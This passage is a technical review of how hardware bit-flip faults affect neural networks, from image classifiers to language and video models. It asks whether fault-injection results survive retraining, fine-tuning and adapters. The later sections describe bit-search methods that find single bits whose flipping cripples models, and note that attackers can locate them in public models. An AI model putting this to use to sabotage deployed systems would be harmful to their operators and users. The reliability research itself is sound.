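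The exception, a copy of one of the digit classifiers modified to use the PReLU activation function, supports this explanation. PReLU shrinks negative sums instead of replacing them with zero. An extremely large negative sum is still very large after shrinking, so the negative weights became vulnerable too, and the share of vulnerable weights rose from 50.2% to 99.2%.

Some of the stability comes from the method. To save time, Hong and colleagues tested only bit 30 in the five ImageNet networks, so they could not have found differences in the other bits.

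This result therefore probably holds after retraining for a ReLU network in FP32. But the share stays stable because it doesn't measure most of what training changes. A network could become much more sensitive to flips in its other bits, with each flip removing 5% of its accuracy, and still have the same share. A stable share also doesn't mean that the same weights are vulnerable in each network, a question Hong and colleagues examined separately in a transfer-learning test.

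The stability disappears once the values are limited in size. Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU in two ImageNet classifiers with a version that cuts off activations above the largest value seen in each layer without faults. The weights and fault-free accuracy stayed the same. The vulnerable share fell from 47.3% to 5.3% in AlexNet, but only from 41.1% to 12.1% in VGG16, so AlexNet went from slightly more vulnerable than VGG16 to clearly less vulnerable.

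A fixed limit of 6, known as ReLU6, further reduced AlexNet's share to 2.8% but lowered its fault-free accuracy from 56.5% to 39.8%. A small digit classifier trained with ReLU6 from the start lost no accuracy, and its share was 1.4%. Low precision had a similar effect. In LeNet-5, another digit classifier, the share fell from 49% to zero with 8-bit integers and to 1% with binary weights. The zero covers only single flips that reduce accuracy by more than a tenth. Smaller losses and multiple flips can still occur, as Stutz and colleagues showed in experiments on 8-bit networks.

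### Language and video models

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the exponent-bit finding in much larger networks. They tested two sizes each of the language models GPT2, Llama3.2 and Qwen3. They flipped bits in the registers that a graphics processor's instructions use, so a fault could hit a memory address as well as a number in the network's calculations.

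Flipping bit 30 silently corrupted the output in up to 23.4% of trials with GPT2 and 24.2% with Llama3.2. For the tested positions between bits 16 and 28, the rate was 0.3% to 1.15%. Flipping the sign bit also did far less harm than flipping bit 30.

Crashes, by contrast, were common at every bit position. Over 90% of them came from illegal memory accesses, which an error in any bit of an address can cause. Protecting the high exponent bits would therefore prevent many silent errors but few crashes. Experiments that corrupt only stored weights cannot produce these memory-access crashes.

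Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* that weights, activations and gradients (the values that training uses to adjust the weights) differ in their sensitivity to bit flips. Their defence protects the exponent bits and adds a special form of fine-tuning. It improved GPT-2's perplexity under faults by 36.35 points compared with the unprotected model, but that figure does not separate the effects of the two measures.

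In the largest of these experiments, *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults*, Coalson, Aahad and colleagues (2026) injected more than 300,000 faults into three models that generate video from a text prompt, OpenSora, CogVideoX-2B and Latte. For memory faults, they flipped two random bits in the same weight because error-correcting memory repairs single flips. The weights were in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the same eight exponent bits as FP32 but only seven fraction bits.

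The overall quality score fell by 0.3% to 3.7%, depending on the model and the type of fault, and the three models stayed within about one percentage point of each other. In Latte, faults whose highest flipped bit was the top exponent bit lowered the scores by 46.3% on average, compared with at most 3.4% for any other highest flipped bit.

This probably explains why Latte's layers looked so alike. The average drop was between 4.8% and 7.3% in every block, and 6.4% and 6.3% in the two main types of layer. Each fault flips two random bits out of 16, so the top exponent bit is the highest bit flipped in about 12% of faults. Those faults alone contribute about 5.4 percentage points to the average, and every layer has the same proportion of top exponent bits. As in the survey by Hong and colleagues, one bit position dominates the metric and hides most other differences.

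Coalson and colleagues also ran CogVideoX in three formats. The score fell by 3.1% in bfloat16, 1.8% in FP32 and 1.2% in FP16. Two separate effects are at work here:

- **The share of dangerous bits.** Two random flips hit the top exponent bit twice as often in a 16-bit weight as in a 32-bit one, which roughly accounts for the gap between bfloat16 and FP32. However, an FP32 model stores twice as many bits. In memory with a fixed error rate per bit, it would suffer twice as many faults, and most of its advantage would disappear.
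- **The range.** FP16 has as many bits as bfloat16, but only five of them are exponent bits. Flipping the top one from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, whereas in bfloat16 the factor is 2^128.

The modest average scores hide some conspicuous failures. Coalson and colleagues judged that 28% of 150 videos made under memory faults had major changes, such as an added tree, or severe distortion. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models* (2025) warns of the same problem in language models, where accuracy scores can suggest resilience that the generated text does not show.

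Limiting the range of activation values helps in most of these networks, but by very different amounts. Li and colleagues recorded the normal range of activations in each layer, added a 10% margin, and treated values outside it as faults. In three classifiers, this caught 92.5% of the faults that would have caused silent errors. Ranger, a later method from the same group, limits out-of-range values instead of only detecting them. It improved resilience by a factor of 3 in some networks and 50 in others. The limits are based on the trained network's own activations, so they may need to be reset when the weights change.

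### Size and layer rankings

Evidence is mixed on whether larger networks are safer from hardware faults. In *FKeras*, Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024) studied networks for chips at the Large Hadron Collider, where radiation is about 1,000 times as strong as in space. The networks are autoencoders, which compress data so that another program can reconstruct it. Weng and colleagues flipped every weight bit in three of them, one bit at a time, and called a bit sensitive if flipping it raised the average reconstruction error at all.

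All 10,240 bits of the smallest network were sensitive, compared with 63.5% of the 12,720 bits in the medium network and 6.55% of the 61,344 bits in the largest. The largest network had about 4,000 sensitive bits, fewer than either of the others, so in this case it was safer even at a fixed error rate per bit. But the networks also used different number formats, with eight bits per weight in the smallest, six in the medium one and five or seven in the largest, and the smallest had a different type of first layer.

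The trend did not extend to a fourth network, a CIFAR-10 classifier. It had 459,520 weight bits, more than seven times as many as the largest autoencoder, and 82.72% of them were sensitive. Weng and colleagues counted a bit as sensitive if flipping it made the network misclassify even one of the 8,313 images it had classified correctly. This test gives each bit many chances to count as sensitive, so the high share is unsurprising and can't be compared with an average over 20,000 inputs. The high-order bits again caused most of the added error. In the medium autoencoder, the sign bits were a sixth of all the bits but caused 71% of the total added error.

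The effect of size is also unclear in language models. Chai and colleagues measured how often an error in one component's output led to a wrong final output. This rate was 44% lower in the larger GPT2 model and 46% lower in the larger Qwen3 model than in their smaller counterparts, but 15% higher in the larger Llama3.2 model. When they counted errors by layer instead, the larger GPT2 model looked worse than the smaller one. The effect of size on accuracy under faults also varied by task, but they tested each task on a single question or passage, so the differences may reflect the question or passage chosen more than the task.

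Layer rankings are no more consistent:

| Network | Faults injected into | Most vulnerable part | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CaffeNet | accelerator hardware | later layers | Li and colleagues |
| NiN | accelerator hardware | little difference | Li and colleagues |
| Medium autoencoder | weights | first of two layers | Weng and colleagues |
| GPT2 | GPU instructions | layers 0–1 and 9–10 | Chai and colleagues |
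| Llama3.2-3B | GPU instructions | layer 0 | Chai and colleagues |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GPU instructions | layer 18 | Chai and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPU instructions | layer 24 | Chai and colleagues |
| Latte | weights | little difference | Coalson and colleagues |

Later papers give conflicting summaries of the 2017 study by Li and colleagues. Coalson and colleagues cite it as evidence that early layers are more vulnerable in image classifiers, while the 2025 retrospective on the study reports that faults in later layers are more likely to cause silent errors.

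In *Ares*, the tolerable BER of one CIFAR-10 classifier varied by a factor of 2,781 between its layers. An engineer who protects only the most fragile layers could easily choose the wrong ones by relying on a study of another network.

Findings about types of component may carry over between models better than findings about layer numbers. In all six language models, the most vulnerable component was the final step, which turns the network's internal values into scores for each possible next word, and the least vulnerable was normalisation. Narayanan and colleagues found something similar in an image classifier, where nearly every fault in the operation that picks the winning class led to a wrong answer. Errors this close to the output pass through few later steps that could mask them.

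### How much of the difference comes from the weights

The number format is the easiest cause to isolate in these experiments, because researchers can convert one trained network to several formats and inject faults into each version. Hong and colleagues isolated the activation function in the same way, by replacing ReLU in finished networks. In both cases the rest of the trained network stayed the same, apart from rounding, and the vulnerability changed several-fold.

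The effect of architecture is much harder to isolate, because two architectures cannot share a set of weights. Studies usually test one trained network per architecture, so a difference in measured vulnerability between AlexNet and VGG16 may partly come from differences between their training runs.

Pyne and colleagues found a factor of four between random seeds, which gives a rough idea of how large that effect could be. The six 8-bit classifiers in the retrospective differ by a factor of about five, and the two Llama3.2 models by only 15%. The metrics differ, so the comparison is loose, but differences of that size could come as much from the particular training run as from the design, while the 260-fold effect of the number format is too large for that.

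After the carmaker retrains its pedestrian detector, the high exponent bits will almost certainly still be the most dangerous if the detector uses floating point, and limiting the range of values should still help. Comparisons between architectures cannot show how much the rest of the fault-injection results will change. Measuring that requires experiments that change only the weights and keep the architecture and number format fixed.

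## What retraining and fine-tuning do to measured vulnerability

The carmaker could update its pedestrian detector by training the network again from a new random start, fine-tuning the existing weights on the winter footage, or applying a small patch, such as a few training steps that correct one known mistake. All three keep the architecture and number format the same, but they change the weights by very different amounts. Researchers have directly compared networks trained from different random starts and have compared a handful of fine-tuned networks with their originals, but there is almost no evidence on small patches.

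### Twenty networks from twenty random seeds

A random seed is a number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. Pyne and colleagues trained 20 copies of VGG12, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, varying only the seed. They then flipped random bits across all the weights of each copy, with 50 trials at each bit error rate (BER), and found the BER each copy could tolerate if its error was allowed to rise 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10% above its fault-free level.

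With the weights in two's complement, the tolerable bit error rate (BER) differed between copies by up to a factor of four at the 0.5% and 1% limits, and by up to 4.5 at the 5% limit. Pyne and colleagues report that assuming equal fault tolerance after retraining leads to over 5% more misclassified images. With a fault-free error of 7.5%, a 5% increase is about 38 extra mistakes in 10,000 images, while the 0.5% limit allows about four.

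Differences in accuracy account for much of the factor of 16 that appears when every copy has to meet the same error limit. Without faults, the copies' error rates ranged from 7.5% to 8.6%. A limit set at 1.005 times the worst copy's error rate allows about 864 mistakes in 10,000 images. The least accurate copy makes 860 without any faults, so faults can add only four before it reaches the limit, while they can add 114 to the most accurate copy. When the limit is 1.1 times the worst copy's error rate, faults can add 86 and 196 mistakes, respectively. These margins are much closer in proportion, and all 20 copies reached this limit within a factor of 1.5 of the same BER.

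### Sign-magnitude encoding

The way a chip stores negative numbers affected both the tolerable BER and how much it varied between copies. A sign-bit flip does less damage in sign-magnitude encoding than in two's complement unless the weight's magnitude exceeds half the largest value the format can hold. Fewer than one in 10,000 of VGG12's weights exceeded that threshold.

Pyne and colleagues compared sign-magnitude and two's complement encoding on six networks, and sign-magnitude raised the tolerable bit error rate by up to ten times. To check that the sign bit was responsible, they also simulated two's complement memory in which sign bits never flip. Sign-magnitude matched this perfect protection in three of the networks and came within 20% of it in the others, without any extra bits.

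Sign-magnitude encoding reduced the largest difference among the 20 copies of VGG12 at the 0.5% limit from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2.6. It helped more at the 10% limit, where the variation between copies was less than a sixth of that in two's complement and nearly all the copies reached the limit at a BER of about 0.00001. Pyne and colleagues therefore recommend the encoding for devices that adapt their networks after deployment, and for developers who lack the resources to test many training runs. They still say that engineers may have to retest fault tolerance after every retraining run, even if all the settings are the same.

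### How much of the variation could be noise

A single trial can shift a 50-trial average by the full 0.5% limit. Suppose that at some BER one trial in 50, on average, hits a bit that spoils 200 predictions, and that the other trials do no harm. The true average is then four extra mistakes per trial, exactly at the limit. But 36% of 50-trial campaigns would contain no harmful trial, so the network would look unharmed, and 26% would contain two or more, which would put the measured average at least at twice the limit.

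Real networks behave somewhat like this. About 5% of the trials that Liu and Chen ran on one fixed language model ended in catastrophic failure. At that rate, a batch of 50 trials would contain 2.6 failures on average, but about 7% of batches would contain none and about 12% five or more.

A modest random error in each estimate could produce the factor of four, because it compares the most and least tolerant of 20 copies. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of 20 values from a bell curve is about 3.7 standard deviations. If each estimate of the tolerable BER were typically off by a factor of about 1.45, a fourfold gap would be normal even among 20 copies with identical fault tolerance. Pyne and colleagues do not report repeat campaigns on the same copy, which would have shown the size of this error. The spacing of the tested rates adds a little more error. In the encoding test,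 each of their 50 rates was about 1.3 times the previous one. If they used the same rates here, the factor of 1.5 at the 10% limit is less than two steps.

Some of the variation between copies is probably real. The 5% limit allows ten times as many extra mistakes as the 0.5% limit, so small random errors should matter much less at 5%, yet the largest difference between copies was slightly greater. Rare catastrophic trials could still explain this, since one trial in 50 that adds 1,900 mistakes would be enough to reach the 5% limit. The differences were smaller under sign-magnitude encoding, but this doesn't distinguish real variation from the noise of unlucky trials, because the encoding removes the largest jumps in the weights, which would reduce both.

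A simpler explanation for the convergence at 10% is that this limit lies at the "knee" of the curve, where the error starts to rise steeply with the BER. If a 20% increase in the BER doubles the number of extra mistakes, then a copy that makes twice as many extra mistakes as another will reach the limit at a BER only about 17% lower. The steepness therefore hides both real differences between copies and noise. The convergence does support the idea that the point of collapse depends mostly on the architecture and the encoding, so an engineer could expect it to be in roughly the same place after retraining. However, the chart that Pyne and colleagues cite as evidence shows sign-magnitude networks, and the copies in two's complement varied more.

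Using the same faults for every network makes comparisons less noisy. Stutz and colleagues drew 50 error patterns once and reused them in all their experiments. Each pattern assigns every bit a random number between 0 and 1, and the bit flips if its number is no higher than the bit error rate. Raising the rate therefore keeps all the earlier flips and adds new ones. Reusing patterns should work well for comparing a network before and after fine-tuning, because most weights probably keep similar roles. It helps less when comparing networks trained from different random seeds, since the 5,000th weight may matter much more in one network than in another.

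The advice to retest holds whether the factor of four is real or mostly noise. If it is real, retraining can change the tolerable BER by that much. If it is mostly noise, a campaign of this size cannot determine the original network's tolerable BER either, and the carmaker's old figure was never precise enough to rely on at such a strict limit.

### Fine-tuned language models

*Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of injections into fine-tuned models, over 13 million, with one fault per run. Computational faults flipped one or two bits in a layer's output, and memory faults flipped two bits in one weight.

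Sun and colleagues first compared three general-purpose models with similar designs but different developers and training data. Averaged over tasks and fault types, scores fell by 2.08% in Qwen2.5-7B, 1.92% in Llama3.1-8B and 1% in Falcon3-7B. These averages aren't strictly comparable, because the team ran the full range of tasks only on Qwen2.5-7B. The ranking also depended on the type of fault. On school maths problems, memory faults reduced the score by 13.09% in Qwen2.5-7B and 9.36% in Falcon3-7B, but computational faults harmed Falcon3-7B slightly more.

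Sun and colleagues suggest that Falcon3-7B is more stable because its weights are spread over a wider range, so a flip changes them less. That may be true of some bits, but a weight's original size makes little difference when the top exponent bit flips, and that bit was the most dangerous in both of the models they examined by bit position.

Sun and colleagues found similar losses across five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They think this is because the models share a basic design and probably similar training data. The models have entirely different weights, so the result is also mild evidence that average losses can stay stable from one training run to another. As with the video models, though, one exponent bit may dominate the average and hide smaller differences.

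Sun and colleagues' evidence on fine-tuning comes from comparing two fine-tuned models with their originals. One is a summariser made from Llama3.1-8B, a general model, and the other is ALMA-7B, a translation model made from Llama2-7B. They conclude that fine-tuned models for generating text are more reliable under memory faults, but the only comparison they cite for this is the summariser, which lost less of its score than Llama3.1-8B. They suggest that fine-tuning may have taught the summariser to preserve the structure and fluency of its output, but they did not test this.

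Other explanations fit the summariser's result just as well. It was tested on summarising, the task it was fine-tuned for, and each model's drop in score was measured relative to its own fault-free score. A model that mostly copies sentences from the source text may give errors fewer chances to build up than one that composes its own, regardless of how its weights have changed. The summariser might also withstand faults no better than Llama3.1-8B on other tasks. Each pair contains only one fine-tuning run, so it is unknown whether a summariser fine-tuned with another seed would have done as well.

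In *Resilience Assessment of Large Language Models under Transient Hardware Faults*, Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman (2023) injected faults into five language models, including BERT, GPT2 and T5, and found that the SDC rate varied with the kind of task developers had fine-tuned the model for. Among models fine-tuned to fill in a missing word, the rate also rose with model size. monkemanx (2026), in a blog summary with the same title, gives SDC rates of 0.2% to 1.9% from over 210,000 injections and reports that models fine-tuned to answer questions were generally more vulnerable than those fine-tuned to fill in words.

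This shows that the choice of task matters, but it does not show whether fine-tuning makes a model more or less vulnerable than before. A different task also changes what counts as a wrong output, so two models with nearly the same weights can differ in how often a fault causes a mistake if one chooses a missing word and the other finds an answer in a passage. According to monkemanx, the faults were single flips in the processor's floating-point instructions, and Agarwal and colleagues excluded faults in stored weights. Their results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the summariser's advantage, which appeared under memory faults.

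### Adversarial training

Some updates change how a network is trained without changing its task. One example is adversarial training, which adds adversarial images to the training data. These are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. A carmaker might well ship a network retrained this way as a security update, but in two recent experiments, adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to hardware faults.

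Fasfous, Frickenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Scaling Factors*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two image classifiers. They ran the networks in 8-bit integers on a working accelerator and flipped bits at the inputs of its multipliers. They tested each network under 90 combinations of flip rate, bit position, target (weights or activations) and share of multipliers affected. For each combination, they ran 10,000 test images and counted a prediction as a failure if it differed from the same network's fault-free prediction.

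| Network | Training | Fault-free accuracy | Mean failure rate | Weight faults only | Activation faults only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | ordinary | 92.03% | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| ResNet20 | adversarial | 81.58% | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| ResNet20 | adversarial, strong weight decay | 77.72% | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| ResNet56 | ordinary | 92.94% | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| ResNet56 | adversarial | 82.71% | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
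| ResNet56 | adversarial, strong weight decay | 83.37% | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.42 |

Adversarial training raised the mean failure rate by 62% in ResNet20 and by 95% in ResNet56. Fasfous and colleagues attribute this to the quantisation scale, which was up to about seven times as large in some layers of the adversarially trained networks. Adversarial images contain pixel patterns that do not occur in ordinary photographs, and a network trained to handle them learns weights and activations that cover a wider range. The wider range enlarges the scale, which increases the error from each bit flip.

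Based on this explanation, they tried to reduce the failures by increasing weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, from 0.0004 to 0.05. This brought the scales back to about the level of the ordinary networks, but it removed only about 39% of the extra failures in ResNet20 and about 33% in ResNet56, so large scales were not the whole cause. Fasfous and colleagues attribute the rest to the trained parameters of the batch normalisation layers, which the penalty does not directly shrink.

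The results for weight faults fit the explanation even less well. Stronger weight decay reduced failures from activation faults by about a quarter, but slightly increased those from weight faults. This may be because shrinking the weights and their scale together makes no difference, as Stutz and colleagues found in the earlier experiment. Adversarial training may also increase failures for a reason unrelated to the scale. The adversarially trained networks were about ten percentage points less accurate, and if they were also less certain of their predictions, a smaller error would be enough to change those predictions.

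The scale could not have played any part in the other experiment. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained a small digit classifier for ten epochs (passes through the training data), then for five more that included adversarial images. They simulated faults by setting whole floating-point weights to zero in steps, up to 80% of them. The adversarially trained version began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than the ordinary one, and the gap became noticeable once more than 20% of the weights were zero.

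Dangarikar and Merkel propose that adversarial training moves the boundaries between classes into positions that are easily disturbed, though they acknowledge that their results do not prove it. Part of the difference may also come from longer training itself, because the ordinary network did not receive five extra epochs of ordinary training.

Their results also varied greatly across the five runs of each test, each from a different random start. With 40% of the weights zeroed, the adversarially trained network's accuracy averaged 70.41%, with a standard deviation of 31.10 percentage points and a standard error of about 14 points. They attributed the variation to which weights happened to be zeroed, but each run also used a newly trained network, and five runs are too few to separate the two causes.

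### Training that lowers vulnerability

Retraining can also make a network less vulnerable. In fault-aware training, the program injects faults while the network is learning, so the network learns to give the right answer despite them. *FAT* (2020) describes an early version, in which an extra layer replaces randomly chosen activations with faulty values as an image passes through the network. During backpropagation, the program sets the gradients at those positions to zero so that the corrupted values do not directly affect the weight updates.

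*Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) offers perhaps the clearest evidence that such training works. It compares networks trained with and without faults. Fault-free accuracy was identical. When the researchers allowed accuracy to fall by 1%, fault-aware training let one network withstand over 50% more faults and another, MobileNetV2, three times as many. They had to exclude faults in the 32-bit parts of the calculation from the training, because very large errors there made the quantisation scale unstable. The results therefore assume that the hardware protects those parts.

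Larger improvements usually involve more than new weights. *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* reports that mispredictions in ResNet44, another image classifier, fell from 37.5% to 3.7% on CIFAR-10. The researchers had made three changes, and they added them one at a time to see what each contributed:

1. They replaced ReLU with ReLU6. This cut-off improved accuracy under faults by about 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100.
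2. They added fault-aware training, with about 3.75 million injections. On its own, this step brought very little further improvement.
3. They moved the cut-off ahead of the normalisation layers. The gain in accuracy under faults then reached about 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100.

They blame the weak second step on injected faults that distorted the normalisation averages during training. They never tested the new layer order without fault-aware training, so it isn't clear how much of the final gain comes from the training. They also report that the hardened weights have about half the magnitude of the ordinary ones. But their figures average positive and negative weights, which largely cancel out, so the averages are a poor measure of a weight's typical size.

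The type of fault in training matters too. Single bit flips in a layer's output had no visible effect on what ResNet44 learned, so the researchers corrupted whole blocks of values, following patterns from particle-beam experiments and circuit simulations. They applied these faults to 75% of the images in each batch and gradually increased the size of the faults. Training took about 70 minutes instead of 50.

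For permanent faults, the gains can be far larger. With the method in *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025), a 4-bit version of the image classifier VGG-13 tolerated stuck-at faults in up to 20% of its bits, and a 3-bit version up to 30%. The method rounds each weight to the nearest value that its faulty memory cells can still hold, and adds a training penalty that accounts for the faults. This rounding requires knowing which bits are stuck. These percentages are not comparable with a tolerable BER for random flips, because soft errors can occur in any bit and their locations can't be known in advance.

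*ESupNNet* (2026) points out that fault-aware training requires retraining the whole network, which uses a lot of energy and can lower fault-free accuracy. It adds that developers cannot take a network they have already validated and deploy it unchanged where faults are likely. It is also unclear whether the hardening would survive later fine-tuning, since ordinary fine-tuning does not train for fault tolerance.

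### Small updates and continual learning

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is a common way to fine-tune a large model. The developer freezes the original weights W and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes with W + BA. *Atleus* (2025) describes a chip design that keeps the frozen weights in analogue memory, where they are subject to noise, and the adapter in digital circuits. The researchers added random noise to the frozen weights while they trained the adapter, which learned to compensate and brought accuracy back to within 0.5% of its normal level.

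A small set of new weights can therefore reduce the harm from errors in a much larger set of old ones. However, the errors in this case were small random shifts in many weights at once, which an adapter can learn to offset much more easily than a rare bit flip that makes a single weight enormous. The adapter in *Atleus* was also not exposed to the noise. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) runs most of the adapter's computation on analogue hardware as well, which exposes the new weights to the same kind of errors.

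Continual learning, in which a deployed network keeps learning new tasks, is closer to the carmaker's series of updates. In *RobustNCL*, Putra, Zhou and Shafique (2026) studied it using a spiking version of the image classifier VGG9, in which neurons communicate in brief pulses. They flipped random bits in the stored weights after the first deployment and again after each new task. They compared training a separate part of the network for each task with memory replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into the new training data.

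Fault tolerance depended heavily on the learning method. On handwritten digits, with one bit in a million flipped, final accuracy was 99.38% with memory replay and 50.32% with separate parts, which is no better than guessing between the two classes in each task. The lowest tested bit error rate that reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points was 500 times as high with memory replay as with separate parts, on both the digits and CIFAR-10. It was ten times as high on CIFAR-100, where Putra and colleagues tested fewer rates.

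The faults were present while the network was still learning, so not all of this difference reflects the vulnerability of the finished weights. Putra and colleagues found that bit flips in the parts reserved for later tasks gave those parts bad starting weights, which made them hard to train. The final accuracy therefore combines damage to what the network had learned with damage to its ability to learn more. The results also show signs of noise. In one test with memory replay, accuracy rose from 87.37% at a BER of 0.00001 to 94.14% at five times that rate. Putra and colleagues report only the average accuracy after the last task, so their results do not show how vulnerability changed from one update to the next.

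The carmaker needs to know that change, but no published experiment appears to have measured how it depends on the size of the update. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, come close by flipping the same bits in language models and in the image-reading models built on them, but they also changed the test questions.

If an update changes every floating-point weight by 1%, only about 1.4% of the weights will cross a power of two and change their exponent bits, assuming the weights are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. For nearly all the others, flipping a given exponent bit still multiplies or divides the weight by the same factor as before. With 8-bit integers, a small update may leave most stored weights unchanged. If it shifts each weight by a twentieth of a quantization step, only about one stored integer in 20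 will change.

But the curve need not be smooth, because a patch to the one weight that sets the quantisation scale can alter the effect of bit flips throughout a layer. An adapter's effect also depends on how the system stores it. Merging it into the original weights may change any of them. If it stays separate, the original weights behave like the frozen layers in ordinary fine-tuning, but the adapter adds new places where faults can occur.

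Researchers could measure the curve with existing methods by saving copies of a network after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps of fine-tuning and injecting the same faults into each. Repeating the test on the original network with new random faults would show how much of any difference is noise. Testing a few networks trained from new seeds would show how large a change complete retraining can cause.

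## Whether the most damaging weights stay the same after an update

Experiments on fine-tuning mostly compare average losses, whereas security researchers look for the individual bits that do the most damage. Several groups have tested whether damaging bits found in one network also damage other networks that share its design or some of its weights, and the bits often do. This is the strongest evidence that some fault-injection results still hold after an update.

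### Average vulnerability and the worst locations

A network's average vulnerability can change while its worst locations stay the same. Suppose a network has 10 million stored bits, and flipping any one of 100 particular bits spoils every prediction, while flipping any other bit does no harm. A random flip then spoils 0.001% of predictions on average. After an update, the same 100 bits still spoil every prediction, but 10,000 others now spoil 5% of predictions each. The average has risen sixfold, to 0.006%, but a tester who rechecked only the original 100 bits would see no change.

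Reordering the neurons in a layer changes the addresses of that layer's damaging bits but not the average harm from a random bit flip. Each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights move with it, so the network still computes the same outputs, apart from rounding. Training from a new random seed also moves the damaging bits, whereas fine-tuning probably leaves most of them in place.

### Layers copied from a public model

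Developers often build a classifier by copying the early layers of a public model, freezing them, and training the remaining layers on their own data. Hong and colleagues tested whether vulnerable parameters in the public model were still vulnerable in the derived one. They turned VGG16 into a traffic sign classifier and ResNet50 into a flower classifier, freezing the first ten layers of each. They corrupted 1,000 parameters from each layer of the public model and measured how much the same corruption damaged the derived model.

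All the vulnerable parameters in the frozen layers remained vulnerable after retraining, as did more than half of those in the retrained layers. *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, 2020), a summary for general readers, concludes that damaging bits transfer from the public model to the derived one. An attacker could therefore find them in the public model without seeing the derived model's weights.

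The result for the frozen layers is unsurprising, because their weights stay the same and retraining the later layers is unlikely to suppress the huge values that a flip of bit 30 produces. Retraining might well change the harm from a flip that only doubles a weight.

The result for the retrained layers is weaker than it looks. In their main survey, Hong and colleagues classed 42% of VGG16's parameters and 48% of ResNet50's as vulnerable. If retraining had kept those shares but changed which parameters were vulnerable at random, 42% to 48% of the originally vulnerable parameters would still have been vulnerable. The reported overlap of "more than half" is only slightly above that range, although the true overlap may be well above half. A large overlap would be easy to explain, because vulnerability in these networks depends mainly on whether a weight is positive, and fine-tuning probably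 changes the sign of few weights.

Both tests froze ten layers, so they don't show how the overlap changes when developers freeze fewer. The comparison between frozen and retrained layers suggests the overlap would shrink, but a network with no frozen layers could still share many vulnerable parameters with its source.

### Language models reused to interpret images

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Developers usually build one by connecting an image-processing network to an existing language model and training the combination, which may change the language model's weights. Wang and colleagues studied three language models and three vision-language models built on each. They picked 64 bits in each language model with each of five search methods. They then flipped the bits at the same locations in the vision-language models, one at a time.

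For each flip, they stored the affected block of weights as 8-bit integers, using a quantisation scale calculated from the weights of the model being tested. The same flip could therefore change a weight by different amounts in the source and derived models.

The table shows at how many of 64 locations a flip at least halved accuracy or raised perplexity to 1,000 or more. AttentionBreaker and progressive bit search are two of the search methods. The ranges cover the three derived models.

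| Source model | Search method | Accuracy halved: source | Accuracy halved: derived | Perplexity ≥ 1,000: source | Perplexity ≥ 1,000: derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | AttentionBreaker | 62 | 62–63 | 48 | 54–60 |
| Mistral-7B | progressive bit search | 44 | 33–46 | 6 | 10–17 |
| Llama-2-7B | AttentionBreaker | 1 | 64 | 61 | 63 |
| Gemma-2-2B | AttentionBreaker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | progressive bit search | 3 | 5–6 | 3 | 5–6 |

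The clearest case is Mistral-7B with AttentionBreaker. Wang and colleagues tested the same 64 locations in each model and found 62 damaging each time. They don't report which locations matched, but at least 60 must have been damaging in both models. Chance cannot explain this, because when another method picked 64 locations in the same model, 63 of them reduced accuracy by less than 10% in the source and in all three derived models.

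The jump from 1 to 64 on Llama-2-7B probably comes from the choice of test. The language model answered four-option multiple-choice questions and got 47.1% right without faults. If faults reduced it to guessing, it would still score about 25%, a relative drop of only 47%, so it would usually not reach the 50% threshold. Mistral-7B started at 64.1%, so guessing would be a relative drop of 61%, enough to pass the threshold. The vision-language models had to write their own answers to questions about images, where guessing scores almost nothing.

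Perplexity is a fairer comparison, because Wang and colleagues measured it on the same text for both kinds of model. By this measure, 61 of the 64 locations were highly damaging in Llama-2-7B and 63 were in each derived model, so Llama-2-7B shared at least 60 highly damaging locations with each of them. The flips also often caused the same kind of failure. In Llama-2-7B, 53 of them made the model begin more than half of its answers with the same string, often a line break or a blank, and 58 to 62 did so in the derived models.

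The locations that progressive bit search picked in Mistral-7B stayed damaging less consistently. Of the 44 that halved accuracy in the source model, at least 11 did not halve it in one of the derived models. In this comparison the tasks differed as well as the weights, so the weights may not be the only reason.

Gemma-2-2B had few damaging locations that could carry over to an updated version. Four of the five methods found none that reduced its accuracy by 10% or more, and the fifth, progressive bit search, found five. Wang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-2B may have less extreme activations than the other two models, but they did not test this.

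They also do not report how much the weights had changed in the derived models, so it is unclear how large an update left these locations still damaging. They chose the locations because flipping bits there was likely to do damage. Flipping a random bit in Mistral-7B is far less likely to halve accuracy, before or after an update.

### Super weights in base and tuned models

Research on compressing language models helps explain why some locations stay damaging after an update. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that a single weight can be essential to a model with billions of them. Setting this "super weight" to zero in Llama-7B reduced average accuracy on seven tests from 70.11% to 35.14% and raised perplexity on one collection of text from 5.67 to 1,211. Setting 7,000 other weights to zero, including some larger than the super weight, reduced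 accuracy only to 69.22%.

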